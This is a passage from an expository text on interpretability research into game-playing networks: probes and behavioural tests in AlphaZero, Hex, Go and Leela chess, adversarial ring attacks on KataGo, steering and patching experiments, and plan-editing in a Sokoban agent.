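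A probe may read information from a network that the network does not use. McGrath and colleagues found that they could partly predict AlphaZero's value output from Stockfish's features, and that threats gained weight in this prediction from about 32,000 training steps, when many concepts also became readable in the activations. This timing suggests that AlphaZero might use those concepts, but both changes could follow from a general improvement in play. A direct test has to change the position or the activations and observe the effect, and they explain why this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen to eliminate the threat of its capture also puts the king in check. Changing the activations leaves the board intact, but may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, so that later layers compute nonsense.

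## Whether search or the network finds a concept first in Hex and Go

AlphaZero's search and its network train each other, so a new concept could appear first in either. Probes of its chess network track which concepts the network contains during training, but not whether the search was already acting on them. Experiments on Hex have compared the two directly. Hex is simple enough that researchers can build positions in which a player who mishandles one particular concept loses.

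### Templates in Hex

Hex players take turns placing pieces in empty hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge of the board to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and the game can't end in a draw.

The bridge is one of the first patterns that Hex players learn. Two black pieces form a bridge when they do not touch but share two empty neighboring cells. If White fills one, Black fills the other and the pieces connect. Like a fork, a bridge works because White cannot stop both of Black's threats with one move.

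In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues tested an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9 by 9 board for nine concepts of this kind. Seven concern connections: the bridge, three larger patterns inside the board (the crescent, trapezoid and span), patterns that guarantee a connection to an edge, and two kinds of ladder. In a ladder, one player pushes along an edge while the other blocks every step. The blocker wins in a "bottleneck", but in an "escape" a piece already in the path lets the attacker through. The other two concern cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can answer any intrusion by making the intruder's cell dead.

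### Shuffled boards and forced replies

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards. They placed the pattern somewhere on an empty board and scattered enemy pieces around it. For the boards without the concept, they used the same numbers of pieces but moved those in the pattern to random cells. They then trained a linear probe on each of the network's eight layers to tell the two kinds of board apart.

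As a control, they applied the same shuffle to the cells of every board. A shuffled board contains the same information as the original, but the pieces of a bridge are no longer near each other. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real boards minus the accuracy of a probe trained on the shuffled ones. A probe that read only the raw input would do equally well on both, because a weighted sum works equally well with the cells in any order. This type of network also starts with no information about which cells are adjacent. Any selectivity must therefore come from what the network has learned about Hex.

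They also built 100 behavioural tests for each concept to find out whether the agent acts on it. In the bridge test, Black's bridge is the last link in a chain from top to bottom, and breaking it would complete White's own chain. White fills one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins by filling the other and loses with any other move. On AlphaZero's scale, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, White's threat has a size of 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible.

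Only such drastic tests are informative, because the agent's training rewards winning but not winning quickly. Every move that preserves a guaranteed win has the same value. In one position where three bridges already guaranteed victory, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that neglects a bridge it doesn't need to win may therefore just be winning another way.

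### What the agent learned first

By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all seven connection concepts. Its scores began to rise about halfway through, and the search improved on the tests before the policy output alone did. Probe accuracy began to improve later than behaviour. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers the concepts and that the network learns them as its policy is trained to match the search.

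This order fits the view that consequences come first. A search doesn't need to represent bridges to find that filling the second cell wins, just as minimax doesn't need to represent forks to find them. A shared feature for bridges would then help the policy output make the same choice anywhere on the board. On this account, both answers to the question about the beginners' chess position are partly right, but at different stages of training.

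However, the search probably needed some guidance from the network even in these short tests, because it ran only 64 simulations per move, too few to try every reply to every move on a board of 81 cells. The correct move also began to score well above the average move before it became the agent's first choice. Lovering and colleagues call the information behind this "pre-conceptual". They checked whether this information was a map of which cells adjoin, but the network learned that map at about the same time as the concepts.

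A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network already represents, because it detects the concept only once the network stores it in a simple form. And in all seven tests, a player is about to complete a winning chain, so an agent with one general rule for interrupting chains might pass them all. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, though they point out that scores differed somewhat between concepts. They also ran no causal test, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent finds the winning reply because of the representation that the probes detected.

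Probes detected the same pattern best in the last layers when it was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it stood alone in the middle of the board. Lovering and colleagues suggest this is either because short-term concepts bear directly on the next move or because the network needs more layers to connect the pattern with both edges. Mate threats also remained detectable in the late blocks of AlphaZero's chess network, which fits either explanation.

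The agent did worst with cells that nobody should fill. At the end of training, it still played dead cells in about 25% of the tests for them. In these tests, the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled the cell. Filling it doesn't change the result if the game is already decided, so the agent may detect dead cells but have no reason to avoid them. Probe scores for these concepts were also lower, which suggests a weaker representation, but training would do little to strengthen a representation that rarely affects the result. A better test would use a position in which filling a dead cell loses the game.

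### Ladders in Go

A bridge test in Hex ends within a few moves. A ladder in Go is simple enough for beginners to follow but may take about 60 moves to play out, which makes it much harder for search to find the answer before the network does.

Go players place stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with one liberty left is in atari, the simplest board threat.

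In a ladder, the attacker puts a stone in atari. The defender extends it, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one to put the group in atari again. This repeats in a diagonal zigzag until it reaches the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the group. But if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already stands in the path, the defender can connect to it and escape.

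*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* notes that ELF OpenGo, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, only partially mastered ladders. Du (2023) writes in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* that many Go programs, including KataGo, have a separate hand-written routine that works out ladders for the network. Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, has no such routine.

In *How LZ reads out ladders*, an amateur posting as xela tested seven successive Leela Zero networks on a few ladder positions, with 2,000 simulations per move. The earliest network could already challenge strong amateurs, but it failed to start a ladder that would have worked. Even with a million simulations, it used 967,909 on a different move and only 13,831 on the ladder. Three medium-sized networks misjudged a ladder that did not work, because they read a few steps and stopped. The largest network,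 with 40 blocks, answered correctly without reading the ladder.

Another forum member then showed how a network's confidence can keep the search from finding a mistake. Black had placed a stone in the path of a ladder, so the threatened stone could now escape. In 1.3 million simulations, a search using a still later Leela Zero network tried the escape only three times. Once the forum member played it on the board, about 2,000 simulations were enough to lower White's estimated chance of winning. These few positions don't establish how often this happens, but they show that search does not always find a concept before the network does. When the proof is dozens of moves deep, the search depends on the network to guide it to the right line.

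### One channel for ladder breakers

Du tested Leela Zero's network on ladders with the search switched off. The network has 40 layers, each producing 256 channels, which are grids with one activation per board point. Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether a ladder breaker was present. The policy output gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

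To find the activations responsible, Du used activation patching. This means running the network on the position without a breaker, but replacing some of its activations with those from the position with one. If p is the probability of the ladder move,

effect = (log p after patching − log p without breaker) / (log p with breaker − log p without breaker)

An effect of 0% means that replacing the activations made no difference, and 100% means that the replaced activations account for the whole change. Replacing only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. This representation clearly passes the test of use, one of the four tests for having a concept, which the Hex experiments did not include.

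The representation forms too early for the network to have played the ladder out. Information can travel at most two points per layer, so in one of Du's examples the breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth layer, and channel 118 already differed sharply between the two positions by that layer. Du concludes that the network uses a simple heuristic and does not search internally. Activations in some other channels seemed to track the ladder step by step, and a researcher who looked only at activations might well have reported look-ahead, but patching showed that these channels had no effect on the judgement.

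Channel 118 is much narrower than the human concept. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones to remove the ladder, the policy output changed completely but the channel hardly changed. The channel seems to register a defending stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network must determine whether a ladder exists. It is also used only for ladders that run from upper right to lower left. Ladders in other directions appear to have their own similar channels, although a person would see them all as the same pattern rotated. The network was also much less reliable on ladders that had already run an unusually short or long distance, so Du's test positions used only two starting lengths.

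The channel does not make the whole computation simple either. Du identified 154 layer-channel combinations that help form it, but these reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

### Words from Go commentary

Du chose a pattern with an exact definition, but much of Go's vocabulary is vaguer. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from human commentary instead. They collected 458,182 comments on 9,524 full-sized games from a website where volunteers reviewed other members' play. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given word.

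They probed ELF OpenGo and a weaker network trained to imitate recorded games. They measured each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random position whose comment contains the word higher than a random position whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Word | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
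| Fuseki | The opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Alive | Cannot be captured | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Force | Require an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The 30 Go terms were easier to predict than 60 ordinary words. But the ordinary words included "threat", "attacking" and "defending", so the comparison does not separate strategic words from non-strategic ones. Words that involve threats had some of the lower scores. "Fuseki" may score well only because a probe can detect an opening from the small number of stones on the board.

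The low scores are weak evidence that the networks lack the concepts. Reviewers seldom mention an atari that both players can see, and they sometimes discuss moves that nobody played, so the probe has to predict what a person would find worth saying. When Tomlin and colleagues used short programs to label four patterns on the board itself (cuts, eyes, walls and ladders), the average AUC was 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. Ladders were the hardest of the four. Across the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, even though one network was far stronger. This suggests that the scores depend more on the comments than on how well each network understands Go.

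The probes detected board patterns most easily in early layers and words from the commentary most easily in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions like those in the commentary. That interpretation is reasonable, but they do not claim that either network uses what the probes found.

### When "alive" means something else

Go players call a group alive if the opponent cannot capture it. A group is normally alive if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Every strong player needs some version of this concept, so one might expect a superhuman program to have learned it thoroughly.

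Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a kind of group that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, persistently misjudges. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

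The adversary makes a small living group inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is much too late to save the stones.

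With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary is not a good Go player in general, since it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

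Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. People have also used the method to beat other leading programs.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, so it could naturally count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total comes back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. A ring with 6 liberties might appear to have 12 or 18. In a later comment on Du's essay, Wu suggested that the network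 may count eyes twice in the same way, which would better explain why it treats rings as completely safe.

Wu edited several such positions to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and KataGo's error disappeared. He estimated that large rings matter in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed only in the stone that completes the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed strongly. The network therefore responds to the ring in some way, even though its evaluation is wrong.

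A network's concept may differ from the human one without being worse. Wu points out that expert players do not count literal liberties either, but estimate how many moves a capture would really take. With rings, however, KataGo's version of the concept causes it to lose the game. KataGo's substitute for "alive" agrees with the human concept in nearly all the positions it met in training, but fails in others where a person would have no special difficulty. It generalizes only to new cases that resemble KataGo's games against itself.

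The weakness also limits the conclusion from Hex. The network can learn a concept from search only in positions that self-play reaches and along lines that the search explores. A network that evaluates a ring as safe presumably assigns low probability to moves that defend it, so the search seldom finds that those moves are necessary.

### Defences against the ring attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a defended network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one defence, they alternated between training the adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds each. For the other,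 they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly instead of passing information from neighbour to neighbour.

They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table gives results for ring attacks, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Games won by the adversary |
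|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. Another adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move by exploiting a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

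The vision transformer's losses suggest that passing messages between neighbours is not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only itself may never have to correct an error that both sides share. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or a different design would solve the problem. KataGo's training has continued since May 2024, so its current networks may be harder to beat than those in the table.

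The nine-round experiment provides the clearest evidence of what the network had learned. Every adversary it produced used a ring, and the rings differed mainly in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A person would consider these variations minor and about equally easy to defend against. The defended networks reliably beat the adversaries they had trained against, but a new variation could still defeat them. Even after thousands of games decided by rings, they had learned to handle particular kinds of ring but had not learned the general fact that the opponent can capture one.

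## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Probes don't show whether an agent uses the information they detect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that pushing language models' activations in a direction found by a probe only weakly changed their actions in games such as a generalised version of Kuhn's poker. Researchers have run similar tests on chess networks.

### Patching, ablation and steering

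Activation patching, which Du applied to ladders in Go, copies activations from one position into another. The beginners' position could receive activations from a version with White's bishop on b5 instead of c4, where the queen's capture on f7 is no longer mate. If the activations for f7 carry the information that White threatens mate there, replacing them should make the network more likely to play the losing knight move to f6.

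Ablation removes part of the computation, usually by setting its output to zero. It needs no second position, but other parts of the network may make up for the loss. Steering adds to the activations instead:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original activations, d is a direction (a list of numbers the same length as h, such as a probe's weights), and α is the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the activations towards whatever d represents, and a negative α pushes them away.

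Researchers often measure the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

### The squares of future moves

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a Leela network looks ahead with search switched off, meaning whether it computes anything about moves later than the one it is choosing. The network is a 15-layer transformer, and each layer has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads copy information between squares. For each position, a head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that determine how much information one square receives from the other.

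In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. These three moves are the principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. If the network looks ahead, it should compute something about the rook's move to h4 before it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. They discarded those that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, since a simple rule of thumb might be enough to solve them, and those that the main network got wrong, since the researchers would not have known which line of moves to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles. For patching, they made small random changes to each position and kept those that greatly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.

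They then patched one square in one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had changed, had an average effect of only 0.55.

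One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the later landing square to the earlier one, from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for that pair of squares to zero. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 that resemble bishop moves and 29 that resemble rook moves. In puzzles with longer solutions, they stopped information from leaving the later landing square through heads for the type of piece that would land there. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking heads for other types of piece made little difference. The network therefore seems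 to compute what the piece would do after landing.

They also trained a probe that takes the activations of two squares, t and y, and scores y as the landing square of the later move, given that the first move lands on t:

score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V hₜ) + c

The probe learns the matrices U and V and the constant c. It is called bilinear because it multiplies the two squares' activations together, much as an attention head does when it computes a weight. A second probe of the same form then identifies the square the piece comes from. The bilinear probe read the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

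Together, these results are much stronger evidence than a probe score alone, because the squares the probe reads are also the ones where patching changes the move. But the puzzles are unusual in that each has one clearly best line and a weaker network fails it. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position or compares several lines.

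### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network on longer puzzles, sorted by which moves share a landing square. The attention head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head had a strong effect when patched. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that do not.

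Patching showed that the landing square of the fifth move, counting both sides' moves, often affects the network's choice. A probe could read the seventh move only weakly, though better than on a random network, so seven moves seems to be close to the limit. Probes could also read the landing squares of the opponent's moves, but these squares had no strong direct effect unless they were also landing squares of the player's moves.

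Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, to which the network gave roughly equal probability. Patching the landing square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. One would expect this if the network computes both lines and compares them, which would be closer to search than looking ahead along a single line.

Cruz concedes that these results don't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The network could have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to win when Black's king is in the corner, White's queen takes away its escape square and a rook can reach h4. Patching h4 would disrupt that pattern too, because it includes whether the rook can get there. Some results favour a more general mechanism. The heads for knights, bishops and rooks are used in many kinds of puzzle, and L12H12 responds to the same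 arrangement of captures whether it occurs at the start of a line or two moves later. A direct test would be to remove one type of combination from the training games and check whether the network could still find it.

### Threats that never happen

Even if the network looks ahead, the landing squares of future moves are consequences. These are the squares where pieces will go if both sides play well. A board threat depends instead on what would happen if the opponent did nothing, and good opponents usually respond to threats.

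In the beginners' position, Black's best line begins with the pawn move to g6, and White's queen then has to retreat. Black plays g6 to prevent mate on f7, so the mate never appears in the principal variation. A network could therefore represent every move in that variation without representing the threat. In most of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, by contrast, the player to move is attacking and the later move is actually played. Their method could be used to look for threats by patching the square of a mate that the correct move prevents.

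### Units that respond to mate threats

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, came closer to this by breaking a newer Leela network into units that chess players can often interpret. They used transcoders, as Monroe and colleagues did for Maia-3, and a similar technique for the attention heads. Each layer has 16,384 units of each type, and 30 of each type are active on any one square. The researchers looked at the positions that activated a unit most, described what it seemed to respond to, and tested that description with a program.

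| What the unit seems to respond to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A square where the opponent's rook or queen could soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| A check that forces the loss of a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision is the share of the unit's activations that fit the description, and recall is the share of cases fitting the description in which the unit is active. The last row describes almost exactly the threat in the beginners' position. Few squares on an ordinary board are the target of a mate threat, so a precision of 67% is far above chance, but the unit misses nine threats in ten. Lin and colleagues suggest that units with low recall respond to narrower patterns than the descriptions express, in which case it would take several units to cover one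 description. This unit also responds only to queens, so it does not represent mate threats in general. It is in the second of the 15 layers, where the network has done little computation that could follow a line of play, which suggests that the unit recognises an arrangement of pieces.

Lin and colleagues tested the causes of a move in detail in one position. White can mate at once by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3. Black's rook on f7 would defend the pawn, but a black knight on g7 blocks it. The network gave the mate a probability of only 28.8%, behind a pawn capture at 35.8%. Such failures were rare, as the network solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles.

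One unit marks the squares that an opposing rook defends, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook now defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. Later units that mark an attack by the queen also weakened or became inactive. Strongly suppressing three units that carry the bishop's support to h7 reduced the probability to 0.7%.

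The network uses the rook unit in that position, since it became less likely to capture a pawn that now appeared to have a defender. A probe that only counted attackers near the king could not explain this result. But the unit represents defence by a rook, which is only one part of a mate threat.

Two further positions involve threats by the opponent. In one, Black threatens mate on h7 and the network moves a knight to defend the square. Information that the knight can defend h7 first appears on h7 and then passes to the square where the knight will land. In the other, the network chooses a queen check that also prevents a mate. Lin and colleagues traced the causes of a move by keeping the units whose removal most affected its probability. For the queen check, these included one that responds to mate threats by the opposing queen.

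This is the most direct evidence so far that a chess network uses a representation of a threat. But it comes from individual positions, and Lin and colleagues don't report separately how much the mate-threat unit changed the move. A fuller test would be to remove all such units in thousands of positions and check whether the network starts to allow mate while otherwise playing normally.

### Forks and their parts

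Forks allow a different kind of comparison because a researcher can separate one into its parts. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) used an eight-layer Maia-3 network whose input includes the rating of the player it should imitate. Litman ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. Averaging the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, gives the average depth at which heads contribute to that move.

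When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight moves that fork the king and queen increased by 0.86 layers. When Litman edited the positions so that the same move only gave check or only attacked the queen, the increases were 0.40 and 0.34 layers. The fork's increase is larger than the other two combined, which Litman considers consistent with a fork feature that is more than a check plus an attack on the queen.

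The comparison is suggestive, but the three moves differ in what they achieve. A fork of king and queen wins the queen, whereas a lone check or a lone attack on the queen usually wins nothing, so the heads might be responding to the gain rather than the fork. Litman showed that the network's growing confidence in a move cannot explain the general shift, because even blunders shift deeper as they become less likely. To test whether the gain explains the response, one would need to compare the fork with knight moves that win a queen without a fork.

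### Puzzles solved in the middle layers and lost at the end

A network may also use a representation without acting on it in its final move. Sandmann and colleagues examined the same network as Jenner and colleagues and asked which move it would choose if it stopped early. They removed the contributions of all layers after a given point and passed the result to the usual policy output, which gave one policy for the input and one for each layer.

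These early policies play recognisable but weak chess. In a tournament among them, the rating rose from 351 for the input to about 1,000 by layer 5, then stayed nearly flat until around layer 10. It reached 1,670 at the second-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. In one puzzle, early layers gave the most weight to greedy captures, layer 9 to a check, layer 12 to a quiet rook move, and only the final output to the correct knight sacrifice.

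In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Using selection criteria like Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line after the first move.

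Most of the correct moves were forcing, as 76.9% gave check and 77.9% captured something (many did both), and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. But when Sandmann and colleagues gave it the positions after each move, its value output rated the position after the correct move as better in 97.0% of puzzles.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. The landing square of the later move again had an outsized effect, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the one relevant weight in L12H12 reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one mate-in-two, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. So part of the small probability the network still gave the correct move came from look-ahead.

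Something in the last layers outweighs this information. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the final step of that layer must have displaced it. Anyone who predicted the network's move from its look-ahead would have been wrong in every one of these puzzles. A representation can therefore pass the test of use without deciding the move.

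### A shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They measured this with hand-written scores from Stockfish 8, including its threats term. If pₗ(m) is the probability that the policy at layer l gives to move m, and c is one of these scores, then the layer's preference for c is

Δcₗ = sum over all legal moves m of pₗ(m) × [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

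Suppose c measures how safe a player is from the opponent's threats, in hundredths of a pawn. A policy gives 70% probability to a quiet move that raises c by 40 and 30% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 20. The policy's preference for c is the probability-weighted average of these changes, 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 20 = 22. Early and middle layers tended to favor moves that increased the player's own threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

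To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they steered the network against it. They calculated how a small change in each activation would change the final policy's preference for a score, then averaged this over positions from ordinary games to get the direction d. Steering worked best at layer 13, when it reduced the preference for limiting the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4% (measured on puzzles they had not used to choose the steering strength), far more than with random directions. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they had kept separate.

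This is good evidence that a preference for certain kinds of moves causes much of the forgetting, but steering did more than restore lost solutions. In the general set, the network newly solved 519 puzzles with steering and lost 129 that it had solved before. It recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that nearly half of the 519 had never been solved at any layer. Puzzles reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so a general push towards aggression would help with both groups. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles are unrepresentative in this way and that they have not identified the mechanism behind the preference for safety.

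The result also does not show that the network represents threats. Sandmann and colleagues defined the steering direction by its effect on the moves the network chooses, and scored those moves with Stockfish. The same calculation would work for any number a program can compute from a position, such as how many pieces are on dark squares. It would give a direction that leads the network to put more pieces on dark squares, even if nothing in the network represents square colour.

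Steering along the threats direction therefore shows control over consequences, because it makes the network choose moves that leave the opponent with a higher threats score. It may do this by making checks and captures more attractive in general. If the direction encoded threats themselves, pushing against it should make the network miss real ones, such as the mate on f7. The puzzles hardly test this, because in most of them the player to move is attacking.

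### What the training target favours

The policy output is trained to match the search's visits, so Sandmann and colleagues tested whether poor search targets could explain the forgotten puzzles. They ran the self-play search on each one with the settings used in training. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would have pushed the policy towards the correct move.

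They probably never occurred. A preference for safe moves would have helped the network in the games it trained on, and it carries over to rare positions where a sacrifice wins. With enough search, the full engine finds the correct move in forgotten puzzles, though it needs more search than it would with the second-to-last layer's policy. In solved puzzles, the final layer makes the search more efficient. Search can thus correct a network that computes the right consequences but doesn't use them to choose its move.

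### Editing a plan in Sokoban

The clearest case of a representation that an agent uses comes from Sokoban, a game without an opponent. The player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play by trial and error, with no search program and no built-in model of what its moves do. The network keeps a memory between moves and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

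Bush and colleagues defined two concepts for every square of the 8 by 8 grid. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes that read only the activations for a single square predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

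These paths developed as a plan would, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the extra computation made the predicted paths more accurate. Extra time began to help the network solve more levels at about the stage in training when the probes could read its plans reliably.

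To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to those for squares at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

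| Edited plan | Layer | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the player walks | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Where the player walks | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Where the player walks | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Where the player pushes a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

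Random directions also succeeded fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can be enough to steer the agent away from it. Their results varied widely between attempts, and the probe's directions did better in every row. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the predicted path on the rest of the board also changed to fit the new route, so the network seems to have formed a different plan rather than just changed its next move.

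Bush and colleagues' results show more fully than the chess results do that the network uses what a probe can read. They named the concept in advance, edited it with a simple addition and specified what the agent should do over a whole level. They took their steering directions from probes for the concept itself, whereas Sandmann and colleagues derived their direction from its effect on the output, so its success could not show what the activations represented.

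Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a similar Sokoban network's plan can be read without a probe, because individual channels, called path channels, mark where a box or the player will move in a particular direction. When they erased what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the 37 other channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

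They also identified the connections that extend a path from one square to the next. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made these connections 1.4 times as strong. The mechanism therefore works for much longer routes than any in training, although the connections had to be strengthened to keep those routes stable.

The Sokoban network still represents consequences, namely where it will walk and where the boxes will go. The walls and boxes do not respond to its intentions, so the network never has to represent how another player would respond to a threat.

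## Concepts that describe plans and have no human name

Researchers could look for plans in the Sokoban network because they knew a plan would be a path of steps and pushes across the grid. Chess plans have no such fixed form, and a network that has played millions of games against itself may have plans that people have never named. Researchers can't label those plans in advance, but they can compare the lines of play that the search chooses with those it rejects.

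### Why one position may not be enough

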